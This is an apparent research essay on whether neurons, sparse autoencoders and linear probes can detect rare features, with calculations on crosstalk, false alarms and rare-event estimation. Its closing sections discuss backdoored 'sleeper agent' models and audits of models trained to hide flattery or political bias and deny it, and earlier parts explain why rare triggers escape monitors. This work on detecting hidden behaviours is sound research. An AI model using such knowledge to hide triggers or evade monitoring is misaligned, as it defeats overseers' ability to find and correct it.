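Suppose a neuron fires for its main concept on one token in 10,000 and for a rare trigger on one in 10 million. In 10 billion tokens, it fires a million times for the concept and 1,000 times for the trigger. A researcher who reads 50 of these firings at random has about a 5% chance of seeing the trigger, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Reading the strongest firings first helps if the trigger causes unusually strong activations, but makes the trigger harder to find if it causes slightly weaker ones. A description that omits the trigger would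 be wrong about only one firing in 1,000, which would hardly affect its score. Reading more examples won't help if the trigger never appears in the text.

Neurons have one advantage over sparse autoencoders, because researchers start with a complete list of them. An autoencoder may have no latent for a rare feature, whereas every computation in a feed-forward layer passes through some neuron. But the descriptions of those neurons are still incomplete. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand comes to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

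### Superposition in the residual stream

Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. Across the model's 64 layers, that makes 320 neurons per dimension. If most neurons do different things, their outputs have to overlap in the stream. Interpretable neurons with distinct functions are therefore an argument for superposition in the stream.

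In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes this combined view and expects something like superposition in the stream but not among the neurons of a well-trained model that uses its full capacity. The stream needs compression much more, and superposing features everywhere would cause too much crosstalk. Hänni and colleagues showed that the errors can be corrected, but Linsefors thinks doing so probably isn't worthwhile. A method that splits a model's weights into separate parts has also found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the method finding the parts the model really uses.

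The neuron counts also suggest that later layers can't treat every neuron's output as a separate signal. The largest Gemma 3 model has a width of 5,376 and needs about 286,000 neurons per token. If these neurons wrote unrelated vectors of equal strength, the crosstalk at the end of the residual stream would be about seven times as strong as any one signal. But many neurons probably write related vectors, and their strengths vary widely, so the stream could hold far fewer separate features than there are neurons.

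Even if individual neurons are easy to interpret, overlap makes the connections between them hard to interpret. The strength of the direct connection between two neurons is the dot product of the vector that the earlier neuron writes and the vector that the later one reads. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that this connection can be strong even when the two neurons never interact on real text. They call a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour an interference weight.

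In Qwen3-32B, a neuron in the last layer can receive input from about 1.6 million neurons in earlier layers. If the neurons' weight vectors were random and had length 1, about 560 of these connections would have an overlap greater than 0.05 in size, more than three times the typical overlap. A researcher using the weights to find the causes of a rare behaviour would have to separate the real connections from these chance ones.

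Probes usually read the residual stream, so the limits from earlier sections still apply to them. A researcher can avoid crosstalk in the stream by monitoring a neuron directly, but only after learning that the neuron detects the concept.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five tests researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split further. The "John" neuron seems to play one causal role but not to fire on a coherent set of inputs. The two sides would need to agree on a test, and on a threshold for weak activations, before counting the neurons that have a single meaning.

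Cammarata's 90% estimate would be more convincing if other researchers reproduced it on randomly chosen neurons, using descriptions fixed before testing and test text that includes unusual kinds of writing. They would also need to run the same test on arbitrary directions in the same layer. If agents could describe those directions equally well, their success with neurons would reflect their skill at writing descriptions more than anything about the network. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the estimate.

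To show that neurons superpose features, supporters of the idea would need to identify more features than neurons in one layer of a modern model and show that later layers use those features separately. A long list of autoencoder latents isn't enough, because researchers choose its length. Supporters could replace the example that Cammarata withdrew by finding a clear circuit in which a network spreads one concept across neurons with unrelated functions and a later neuron recovers it.

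Researchers could test this in the residual stream by choosing neurons with distinct functions that outnumber the stream's dimensions, changing their outputs one at a time, and checking whether later layers respond differently to each change. If they do, that would directly show that the stream has more usable features than dimensions.

None of these tests would show whether neuron descriptions include rare functions. To test this, researchers could train several rare triggers into a model at known frequencies and give the model to a team that doesn't know the triggers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, but comparing a finetuned model with its original narrows the search. A harder test would withhold the original model and measure how the chance of finding a trigger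 falls as it becomes rarer.

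## How common must a concept be for a sparse autoencoder to find it?

How common a concept must be for a sparse autoencoder to find it depends on the size of the dictionary, the training method and the amount of data. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest dictionary had about an even chance of containing a concept that occurred once in 12 million tokens. In artificial data with known features, three popular methods missed most features that occurred less often than about once in 40 inputs, although they had a latent available for every feature. A method from October 2026 detects features that occur once in 2,000 inputs, but nobody has tested it on much rarer ones.

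### What a latent is worth

Training a standard sparse autoencoder means minimising the average over all tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M)

where h is the activation vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, z₁ to z_M are the strengths of the M latents, and λ sets the size of the sparsity penalty.

Take a feature with firing probability p and strength c, and assume that its direction doesn't overlap with any other. If no latent represents it, the squared error is c² every time it is active. A latent with the right direction removes most of that error, though the penalty makes its best strength c − λ/2 instead of c. Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

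p(c − λ/2)²

or about pc² when the penalty is small. A feature weaker than λ/2 doesn't earn a latent however common it is, so the penalty sets a detection threshold for strength as well.

A latent for a feature of strength 1 that occurs once in ten million tokens reduces squared error by an average of 0.0000001 per token. A dictionary that already has a latent for French could use another to capture a slight difference between formal and informal French. If that difference has a strength of only 0.1 but matters on one token in 1,000, the second French latent reduces the error 100 times as much as the rare feature's latent. A dictionary with spare latents can therefore lower its loss more by splitting common concepts than by adding rare ones.

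Rarity also slows learning. The gradient that adjusts a latent's direction is an average over tokens, and only tokens on which the latent is active contribute, so the gradient is proportional to p. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained the autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on 500 million tokens, which would contain the rare feature about 50 times. Only about 50 of the roughly 122,000 training updates would therefore include an example of it.

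Fifty examples may be too few to estimate a feature's direction accurately, even if we already know which tokens contain the feature. Suppose 100 other independent features, all of strength 1, are active on each of those tokens. Averaging the 50 activation vectors, after subtracting the overall mean, gives a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the feature's true direction. Reaching 0.8 takes about 180 examples, or 1.8 billion tokens of ordinary text. Subtracting the features already recognised would reduce the noise and the number of examples needed, but an autoencoder also has to identify which tokens share the feature.

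### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They took concepts of known frequency, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked whether each autoencoder had a latent for them.

The chance of finding a matching latent rose with the concept's frequency and the size of the dictionary. This chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever activated). The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents in that dictionary for only about 60% of them.

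Zipf's law may explain this pattern. Under this law, the frequency of the i-th most common word in a language is roughly proportional to 1/i. If concepts follow the same law and a dictionary's N live latents represent the N most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest concept it finds is proportional to 1/N. Finding a concept one-tenth as common would then require ten times as many live latents.

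Later experiments have shown that a sparse autoencoder can have enough latents and still fail to find a concept. These experiments use artificial activations, so researchers can check the learned directions against the true ones.

### A latent for every feature

Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on an average input. They trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. The four designs differ mainly in how they limit activity:

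- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the input without the later ones.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

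In the second experiment, the features' firing probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

If each design had recovered exactly the most common features, the cut-off would be about one input in 1,100 for TopK and between one in 30 and one in 40 for the three weaker designs. The pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet would suggest a cut-off of one divided by the number of latents, or one in 3,200. With the weaker designs, features would therefore have to be 80–100 times as common as that to be found.

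This test is unusually hard because the features are so crowded. A dot product with a feature's true direction would have crosstalk with a standard deviation of about 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would give about 420 false readings per input. By the earlier compressed-sensing estimate, even a nonlinear decoder that knew every direction would need about 200 dimensions, twice as many as this layer has. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that training can still find the directions, so its drop from 99.9% to 43% when frequencies are unequal is good evidence that the inequality itself is a problem.

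### What the unexplained variance can hide

Explained variance is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found rare features. In the second experiment on artificial data, the rarer half of the features accounted for only about 0.7% of the variance, so an autoencoder could miss all 1,600 of them and still explain more than 99%.

In real models, the fully trained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues left 11–20% of the variance unexplained, which could include an enormous number of rare features. Suppose 100 features of equal strength are active on each token, and the model has another million features that each occur once in ten million tokens. These rare features would add only about 0.1% to the variance. Well over 100 million of them would be needed to account for an unexplained 15%, so the unexplained variance probably comes mostly from something else, such as small errors in reconstructing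 common features.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) studied these errors and found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly made their largest errors on the same text as smaller ones. If the errors came mainly from rare concepts that the smaller autoencoders had no room for, the larger ones should have removed more of the error.

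Even a small amount of unexplained variance can affect the model's performance. Vompa trained autoencoders that explained 99.89% of the variance in one layer of Qwen3-4B, but replacing the layer's activations with the reconstructions raised the model's loss from 1.98 to 2.08. A few very strong features probably made up most of the variance, so the autoencoder could explain nearly all of it while losing weaker signals that the model uses.

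### Random directions that score almost as well

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they usually judge autoencoders by how useful and interpretable their latents are. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these tests can distinguish a properly trained autoencoder from one that is partly random. They made two partly random versions by fixing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. In a third version, they trained the decoder's directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

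The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The probing test measures how well a single latent identifies concepts such as a text's language or topic. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts about Paris.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
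| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also described the second version's latents almost as well as the fully trained version's. Its descriptions predicted with 88% accuracy whether a latent would activate, compared with 90% for the fully trained version.

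Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random versions match full training, but no single version does so on every test. The random decoder has the best probing score, while the decoder that could change slightly during training has the best editing score. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

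The versions with a constrained decoder are also less random than they seem. Their encoders can learn freely, and the encoder alone determines when a latent activates, which is all that the probing and description tests use. A decoder direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one feature at right angles to that starting direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions. The version with a random encoder is a cleaner control, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate.

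Noise in the tests accounts for part of the similarity. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeatedly scored the same autoencoder with different random seeds. On the standard version of the single-latent probing test, two individual runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap of about 0.03 between full training and the best random version. Two other common tests gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained.

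So these results are a strong criticism of the tests, but they don't show that autoencoders learn nothing. They also reveal little about rare features, because the description test left out any latent active on fewer than one token in a million. That would exclude even a perfect latent for a trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens.

### A larger artificial benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial data that resemble a language model's activations more closely. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Firing probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a specific feature can be active only if the general one is. Some features also tend to occur together.

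They estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They base this on each feature's largest overlap with any other, which averages 0.15 in the benchmark. This average grows so slowly with the number of features that the comparison is very loose. With random directions at Gemma's width, a billion features would give an average of about 0.13, and reaching 0.15 would take roughly a trillion. Ordinary crosstalk is easier to compare, and it is about as strong in the benchmark as it would be in Gemma with 100 equally strong features active.

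The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. The score combines false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The autoencoders therefore failed to use all the information that a linear probe could read.

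When a dictionary has too few latents, minimising squared error encourages latents that mix several features. A rare concept that often accompanies a common one could therefore contribute to the common concept's latent without getting its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that greater variation in feature strength improved the learned directions but made detection worse, because weak activations became hard to distinguish from crosstalk.

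### Fitting the crosstalk

Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose their active latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They should therefore have less crosstalk than autoencoders that choose them all at once.

In SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps to fit the activations without learning the underlying features.

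This result may depend on the settings. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a slightly modified version of the benchmark, also with 4,096 latents. At 256 dimensions, where features overlap most, the average similarity between matching pursuit's directions and the true ones was 0.68, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Matching pursuit did even better with one latent for every feature.

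The ranking of the other designs isn't stable either. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings, TopK recovered features best, while Matryoshka came last at the same level of activity. It is therefore risky to choose a design based on a single ranking.

### Larger dictionaries and targeted data

Larger dictionaries can find rarer concepts, as the Claude 3 Sonnet results show, but the dictionary size needed grows quickly as concepts become rarer. By the same pattern, an even chance of finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires about a billion live latents. For a layer with a width of 4,096, the encoder and decoder would then have about 8 trillion weights in total. Many latents in very large dictionaries never activate, so more than a billion would have to be trained.

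A larger dictionary also offers more chances for a misleading match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared latents from two image models with human labels. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but even untrained autoencoders scored higher when they had more latents. The paper also tested the latents on pairs of images made to differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. The latents matched to the changed attribute tended to respond less accurately in larger dictionaries, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. These attributes were mostly visible and easy to name, so the result doesn't show that smaller dictionaries are better at finding rare concepts.

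Training a sparse autoencoder on targeted data makes a concept more common in what it sees. Suppose a chemical term occurs once in ten million tokens of ordinary text but once in 10,000 tokens of chemistry papers. Switching to those papers makes a latent for the term 1,000 times as valuable. 500 million tokens then contain 50,000 examples instead of 50.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, trained sparse autoencoders on text retrieved for a particular subject and report that they captured more of the subject's rare concepts than general-purpose autoencoders did. In a test that removed gender information from a classifier of people's professions, the specialised autoencoders raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group it classified least accurately.

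This is a promising way to study a known area of risk, such as chemical weapons. It can't help with a hidden trigger that nobody suspects, because researchers wouldn't know which text to collect.

### Decoding in several steps

Vompa's IHT-SAE replaces the encoder's single pass with repeated corrections. It starts with the latents that a TopK encoder selects. It then compares the reconstruction with the original activation vector, adjusts all the latents' strengths to reduce the difference, keeps the strongest latents and repeats. In artificial data, this identified active features that a single pass missed.

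On CLIP, a model that processes images, 16 repetitions raised explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76. On Qwen3-4B, they did not improve explained variance, and the reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.132 instead of 0.100. Matching pursuit raised the loss by only 0.041. Vompa attributes this to the few very strong features in language models, which matching pursuit can remove first.

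These results show at most that the method improves reconstruction, not that it finds rare features. The artificial features were all equally common. Each autoencoder for a real model trained on only about 10 million activation vectors, so a feature that occurs once in 10 million vectors would have appeared about once.

Better decoding can't recover a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced an autoencoder's encoder with repeated decoding but kept the same learned dictionary, and most of the failure to recover features remained. Repeated decoding may help more during training. In one of their own tests, with 4,096 latents in 256 dimensions, active latents could suppress others that overlapped with them. Removing this suppression lowered the average match with the true features from 0.69 to 0.28.

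### Correcting the gradient for rarity

Vafaii and colleagues also address the slow learning of rare features with a method called BeFOND. It uses a natural gradient, which scales each update according to how much changing the dictionary would affect the data it predicts. Changing a rare latent's direction affects few inputs, so its update is scaled up more.

They prove that, under idealised conditions, this exactly cancels the effect of frequency, so the errors in all directions shrink at the same rate. With an ordinary gradient, if the most common feature is N times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least N times as long to learn as the fastest. In SynthSAEBench, N is 800. Adam, the usual training algorithm, corrects for part of the difference by adjusting the step size for each weight, but under similar assumptions the slowest part still takes at least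 28 times as long.

The autoencoders used to test the method had 16,384 latents, the same as the number of features in the benchmark. The table shows the F1 score on the rarest quarter of the features and the number of latents that never activated on a million test inputs. "Retuned" versions include changes meant to keep latents active, along with other adjustments to training.

| Autoencoder | F1 on rarest quarter | Unused latents |
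| --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.85 | 495 |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 or 1 |

BeFOND and the retuning both clearly improve the recovery of rarer features. Much of the original designs' poor performance therefore came from latents that had stopped working. BeFOND beats the best retuned version by only about 0.1 and takes 12–14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. It also combines a corrected gradient with repeated decoding, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the corrected gradient.

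The rarest feature in this benchmark occurs once in 2,000 inputs, or about 100,000 times during training. Some of the retuning would backfire for much rarer features. The retuned JumpReLU regularly checks for latents that have been inactive for about a million inputs and resets them. A latent that had correctly learned a feature occurring once in ten million inputs would have about a 90% chance of being reset at each check, and training includes dozens of checks. Researchers could wait longer before resetting a latent, but this would leave more broken latents in place.

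On Gemma-2-2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,288 latents scored 0.789 on a more reliable version of the single-latent probing test. The best conventional autoencoder trained on the same data scored 0.774. Chanin found that differences of about 0.004 are reliable on this test, so the improvement is probably real. On the editing test, BeFOND scored 0.83 and the best conventional autoencoder scored 0.75. Neither test is specific to rare concepts.

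The correction can make better use of rare examples, but only if they appear in the training data. With batches of 2,048 tokens, a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears in only about one batch in 4,900, and the correction has no signal from it to amplify in the rest. The 50 million tokens of the Gemma experiment would contain the feature about five times.

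## Can a rare feature affect behaviour and still go unseen?

A feature can affect a model's behaviour and still go undetected, even by a researcher who already knows its direction. Its activation may be too weak to distinguish from crosstalk, although a better probe can help with this. The feature may also never be active in the text the researcher examines, in which case no probe can detect it there.

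### Too faint to stand out

Suppose a researcher takes the dot product of one feature's direction with every activation vector from a billion tokens of text. The layer has 4,096 dimensions, and 50 other features are active on each token, all at strength 1. The crosstalk from those features has a standard deviation of √(50/4,096), or about 0.11.

Someone has to check every reading above the threshold, so the researcher allows 100 false alarms in the whole text, or one per ten million tokens. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than 5.2 standard deviations about that often, so the threshold is about 0.57.

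When the feature is active, its reading is its own strength plus crosstalk. At strength 0.57, the reading therefore falls below the threshold half the time, and at lower strengths it does so more often. The researcher would catch the feature in about one of every 150 occurrences at strength 0.3, and in almost all of them at full strength.

| False alarms allowed in a billion tokens | Threshold | Strength needed to catch 99% of occurrences |
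| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 1 million | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Accepting more false alarms improves detection only slowly. To catch half the occurrences of a feature at strength 0.2, the researcher would have to accept about 35 million false alarms.

The calculation assumes that crosstalk follows a normal distribution even 5.2 standard deviations from its mean, where this assumption is least safe. If one token in 1,000 had 200 active features instead of 50, those tokens alone would cause about 4,700 false alarms, and the threshold would have to rise to 0.82 to bring the total back to 100. Real activations contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that these can remain even after whitening, a rescaling that removes correlations between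 dimensions. A researcher can avoid the assumption by running the probe on a billion tokens of ordinary text and setting the threshold at the hundredth-highest reading, but this works only if later text is similar.

### Averaging and better probes

Some features stay active through a whole passage, so a researcher can average their readings over many tokens. If crosstalk is independent across tokens, averaging 16 of them divides its standard deviation by four. The threshold for 100 false alarms then falls from 0.57 to about 0.13.

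In practice, other features in the passage also tend to persist. If they cause half of the crosstalk variance, the threshold falls only to about 0.38. Averaging also makes a feature that is active on a single token harder to detect, because even at full strength it would add only 1/16, or about 0.06, to the average.

Pointing the probe in a slightly different direction from the feature's own can also reduce crosstalk. If 100 very common features cause half of the variance, a probe at right angles to all of them loses only about 1% of the signal and lowers the threshold to about 0.41. This doesn't work when the crosstalk comes evenly from a million features, because a probe in 4,096 dimensions can't be at right angles to them all.

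A researcher usually has to learn the direction from examples, which makes detection harder. Applying the previous section's averaging method to ten examples gives a direction with a cosine similarity of only about 0.41 to the true one. At a false-alarm rate of one in ten million tokens, a probe using this direction would catch about 7% of full-strength occurrences. A probe learned from 50 examples would catch about 88%.

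If we raised the allowed false-alarm rate to 1% of tokens, the ten-example probe would detect about 91% of occurrences instead of 7%.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of each. For the five best probes, it raised the AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) by about 0.05. The extra negatives probably help because they show which directions vary in ordinary text, so training can avoid those directions.

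Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the number this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating 10 or 20 times as many examples reduced performance, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

These results are encouraging for monitoring, but even the stricter measure allowed false alarms on 1% of negative examples. Spam is also a simple concept, as the researchers acknowledge, and it affects many tokens in a message. A faint feature on a single token would be much harder to learn from ten examples.

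### When most alarms are false

The rarer the feature, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears about 100 times in a billion tokens. If it is at full strength and the researcher allows 100 false alarms over those tokens, about half of the alarms are real. With the same allowance, only about one alarm in 100 is real for a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

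A false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for such rare targets. Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, and ten contain the behaviour it is looking for. The monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it caught all ten, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A second test with its own 1% false-alarm rate could reduce the false alarms to about 100, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes.

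Tests often make the same mistakes, because some harmless text closely resembles harmful text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined probes for harmful requests in four families of models. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, yet probes trained on the original models still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset didn't transfer to another.

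The crosstalk calculation leaves out this kind of false alarm because it treats the other active features as unrelated to the target. A question about how a poison works may share many features with a request to make one. A wider layer might then reduce random crosstalk without making the two much easier to tell apart.

A monitor can also look better than it is if it raises more alarms than the method it is compared with. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) therefore compared harm monitors with the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate, and found that the monitors worked no better.

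### Features that never come up

A feature that never appears in the data can still be common enough to matter. If it has a probability p of appearing in each sample, the chance that it appears in none of N independent samples is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/N

If a feature doesn't appear in N independent samples, we can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 3/N. For a billion independent tokens, that limit is about three in a billion.

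But tokens aren't independent, because a feature that appears once in a document often appears there again. Suppose the billion tokens come from a million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If we count each document as one sample, the feature could still appear in three documents per million. If a model processed a billion similar texts a day, the feature would appear in about 3,000 of them.

The limit also applies only to text like the sample. Ordinary web pages reveal little about how often a feature appears when a model manages a company's computers, and even less about a trigger that somebody chose because it almost never occurs naturally.

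Taking more samples is therefore a slow way to detect rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n samples will almost always contain no cases of a behaviour much rarer than one in n. Those samples can't show whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Researchers have developed several methods to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event to happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The method changes the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method can estimate probabilities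 of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

This works for one prompt and a kind of harm the researchers already have in mind, but it doesn't search for an unknown prompt that would cause that harm.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a researcher might split a one-in-a-billion event into nine stages, each reached by one in ten cases from the previous stage. The method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing the event. There might be no such score for a behaviour that depends on an exact phrase, since an input with most of the phrase could have no more effect than an input with none of it.

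Estimates of very rare events are also hard to check. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts from a specified distribution lead to severe responses, in ten open models and some available only through an API. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever the study ran both. It doesn't claim the same accuracy for its estimates of much rarer events, which direct sampling couldn't check.

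### The model has to read the feature too

The main argument against undetectable features is that a feature can affect behaviour only if some later part of the model responds to it. That part receives the same activation vector that a researcher can record, with the same crosstalk, so a researcher could copy its calculation and detect the feature at least as well. Garg and colleagues quote an early version of this reasoning from Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that a neuron in the next layer can "select" a linearly represented feature.

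The argument works well for a reliable response to a trigger. Suppose one neuron causes a behaviour on 99% of the tokens that contain the trigger and misfires at most 100 times in a billion tokens. According to the earlier table, the feature needs a strength of at least 0.83, or the equivalent with a better reading direction. A researcher who monitored the same neuron would detect the trigger just as reliably.

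A feature can have a small effect on a model's output even if no single reading of it would pass a researcher's threshold for detection. Suppose a feature at strength 0.3 raises the probability of a certain word from 1% to 2.7% on average. The layer can pass on the whole noisy reading without first classifying the feature as present or absent, so the feature changes the output slightly in many cases. A researcher could measure the average effect, but only after working out which texts contain the feature.

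Nonlinear reading, which Vompa considers possible in transformers, is another potential exception. But the result of a nonlinear calculation has to appear somewhere before the model can act on it, and a probe there could probably read it easily. The hard part is finding the right layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for instance, trained their probes on a single layer of each model and plan to test others.

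A model can also combine evidence that is weak on each token. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.2 on each of 30 tokens. A researcher who checks each token separately, with a threshold of 0.57, has only about a 1% chance of detecting it anywhere in the passage. An attention head that averages the tokens gets a signal about ten times as large as the noise, if the crosstalk is independent across tokens. The researcher can also combine the tokens, but has to choose a probe that does this. Some of Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes, for example, learn how much weight to give each token.

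Individual neurons can contribute just as little. If 50 neurons each supply 2% of an effect, switching them off one at a time will hardly change the model's answer. But if the neurons represent related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts, looking for groups of related neurons may reveal an effect that ranking single neurons would miss.

I think the argument's most serious weakness is that it assumes the researcher knows which direction to read. The network learned that direction from many examples, but the researcher may not have any.

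The direction is present in the weights, so in principle a researcher could monitor the input to every neuron. Monitoring a million directions over a billion tokens, with still only 100 false alarms in total, raises the threshold only modestly, from 0.57 to about 0.81. But if the text doesn't contain the trigger, the neuron that detects it either stays inactive or responds to something else, so nothing in the readings would distinguish it from the other neurons.

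A probe that perfectly separates ten suspicious examples from ordinary text is weak evidence that the model has a corresponding feature. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate a few thousand activation vectors into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. The researcher needs to test the probe on new examples.

So somebody who knows where to look should be able to read a feature that reliably controls behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee that anybody will find it.

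### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers test how well auditors search in practice by training models to have a particular flaw and asking somebody else to find it. They call such a model a model organism. Its main advantage is that the researchers already know what the flaw is.

Some of the earliest tests used "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave when a trigger appears. In 2024 Anthropic researchers described simple probes that could catch these models. They built the probes from a few general questions, so they didn't need examples of the trigger.

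*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used the same questions to find directions in 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters, then tried to switch off the backdoors by pushing the models' activations along those directions. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because a direction can indicate that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehaviour.

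Other audits look for a hidden goal. In a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams that didn't know what was wrong investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how other AI models score answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders.

AuditBench itself is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, and followed each with two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting to it. An AI agent then investigated each model, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

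| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that continues many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that generates many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that supplies the start of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

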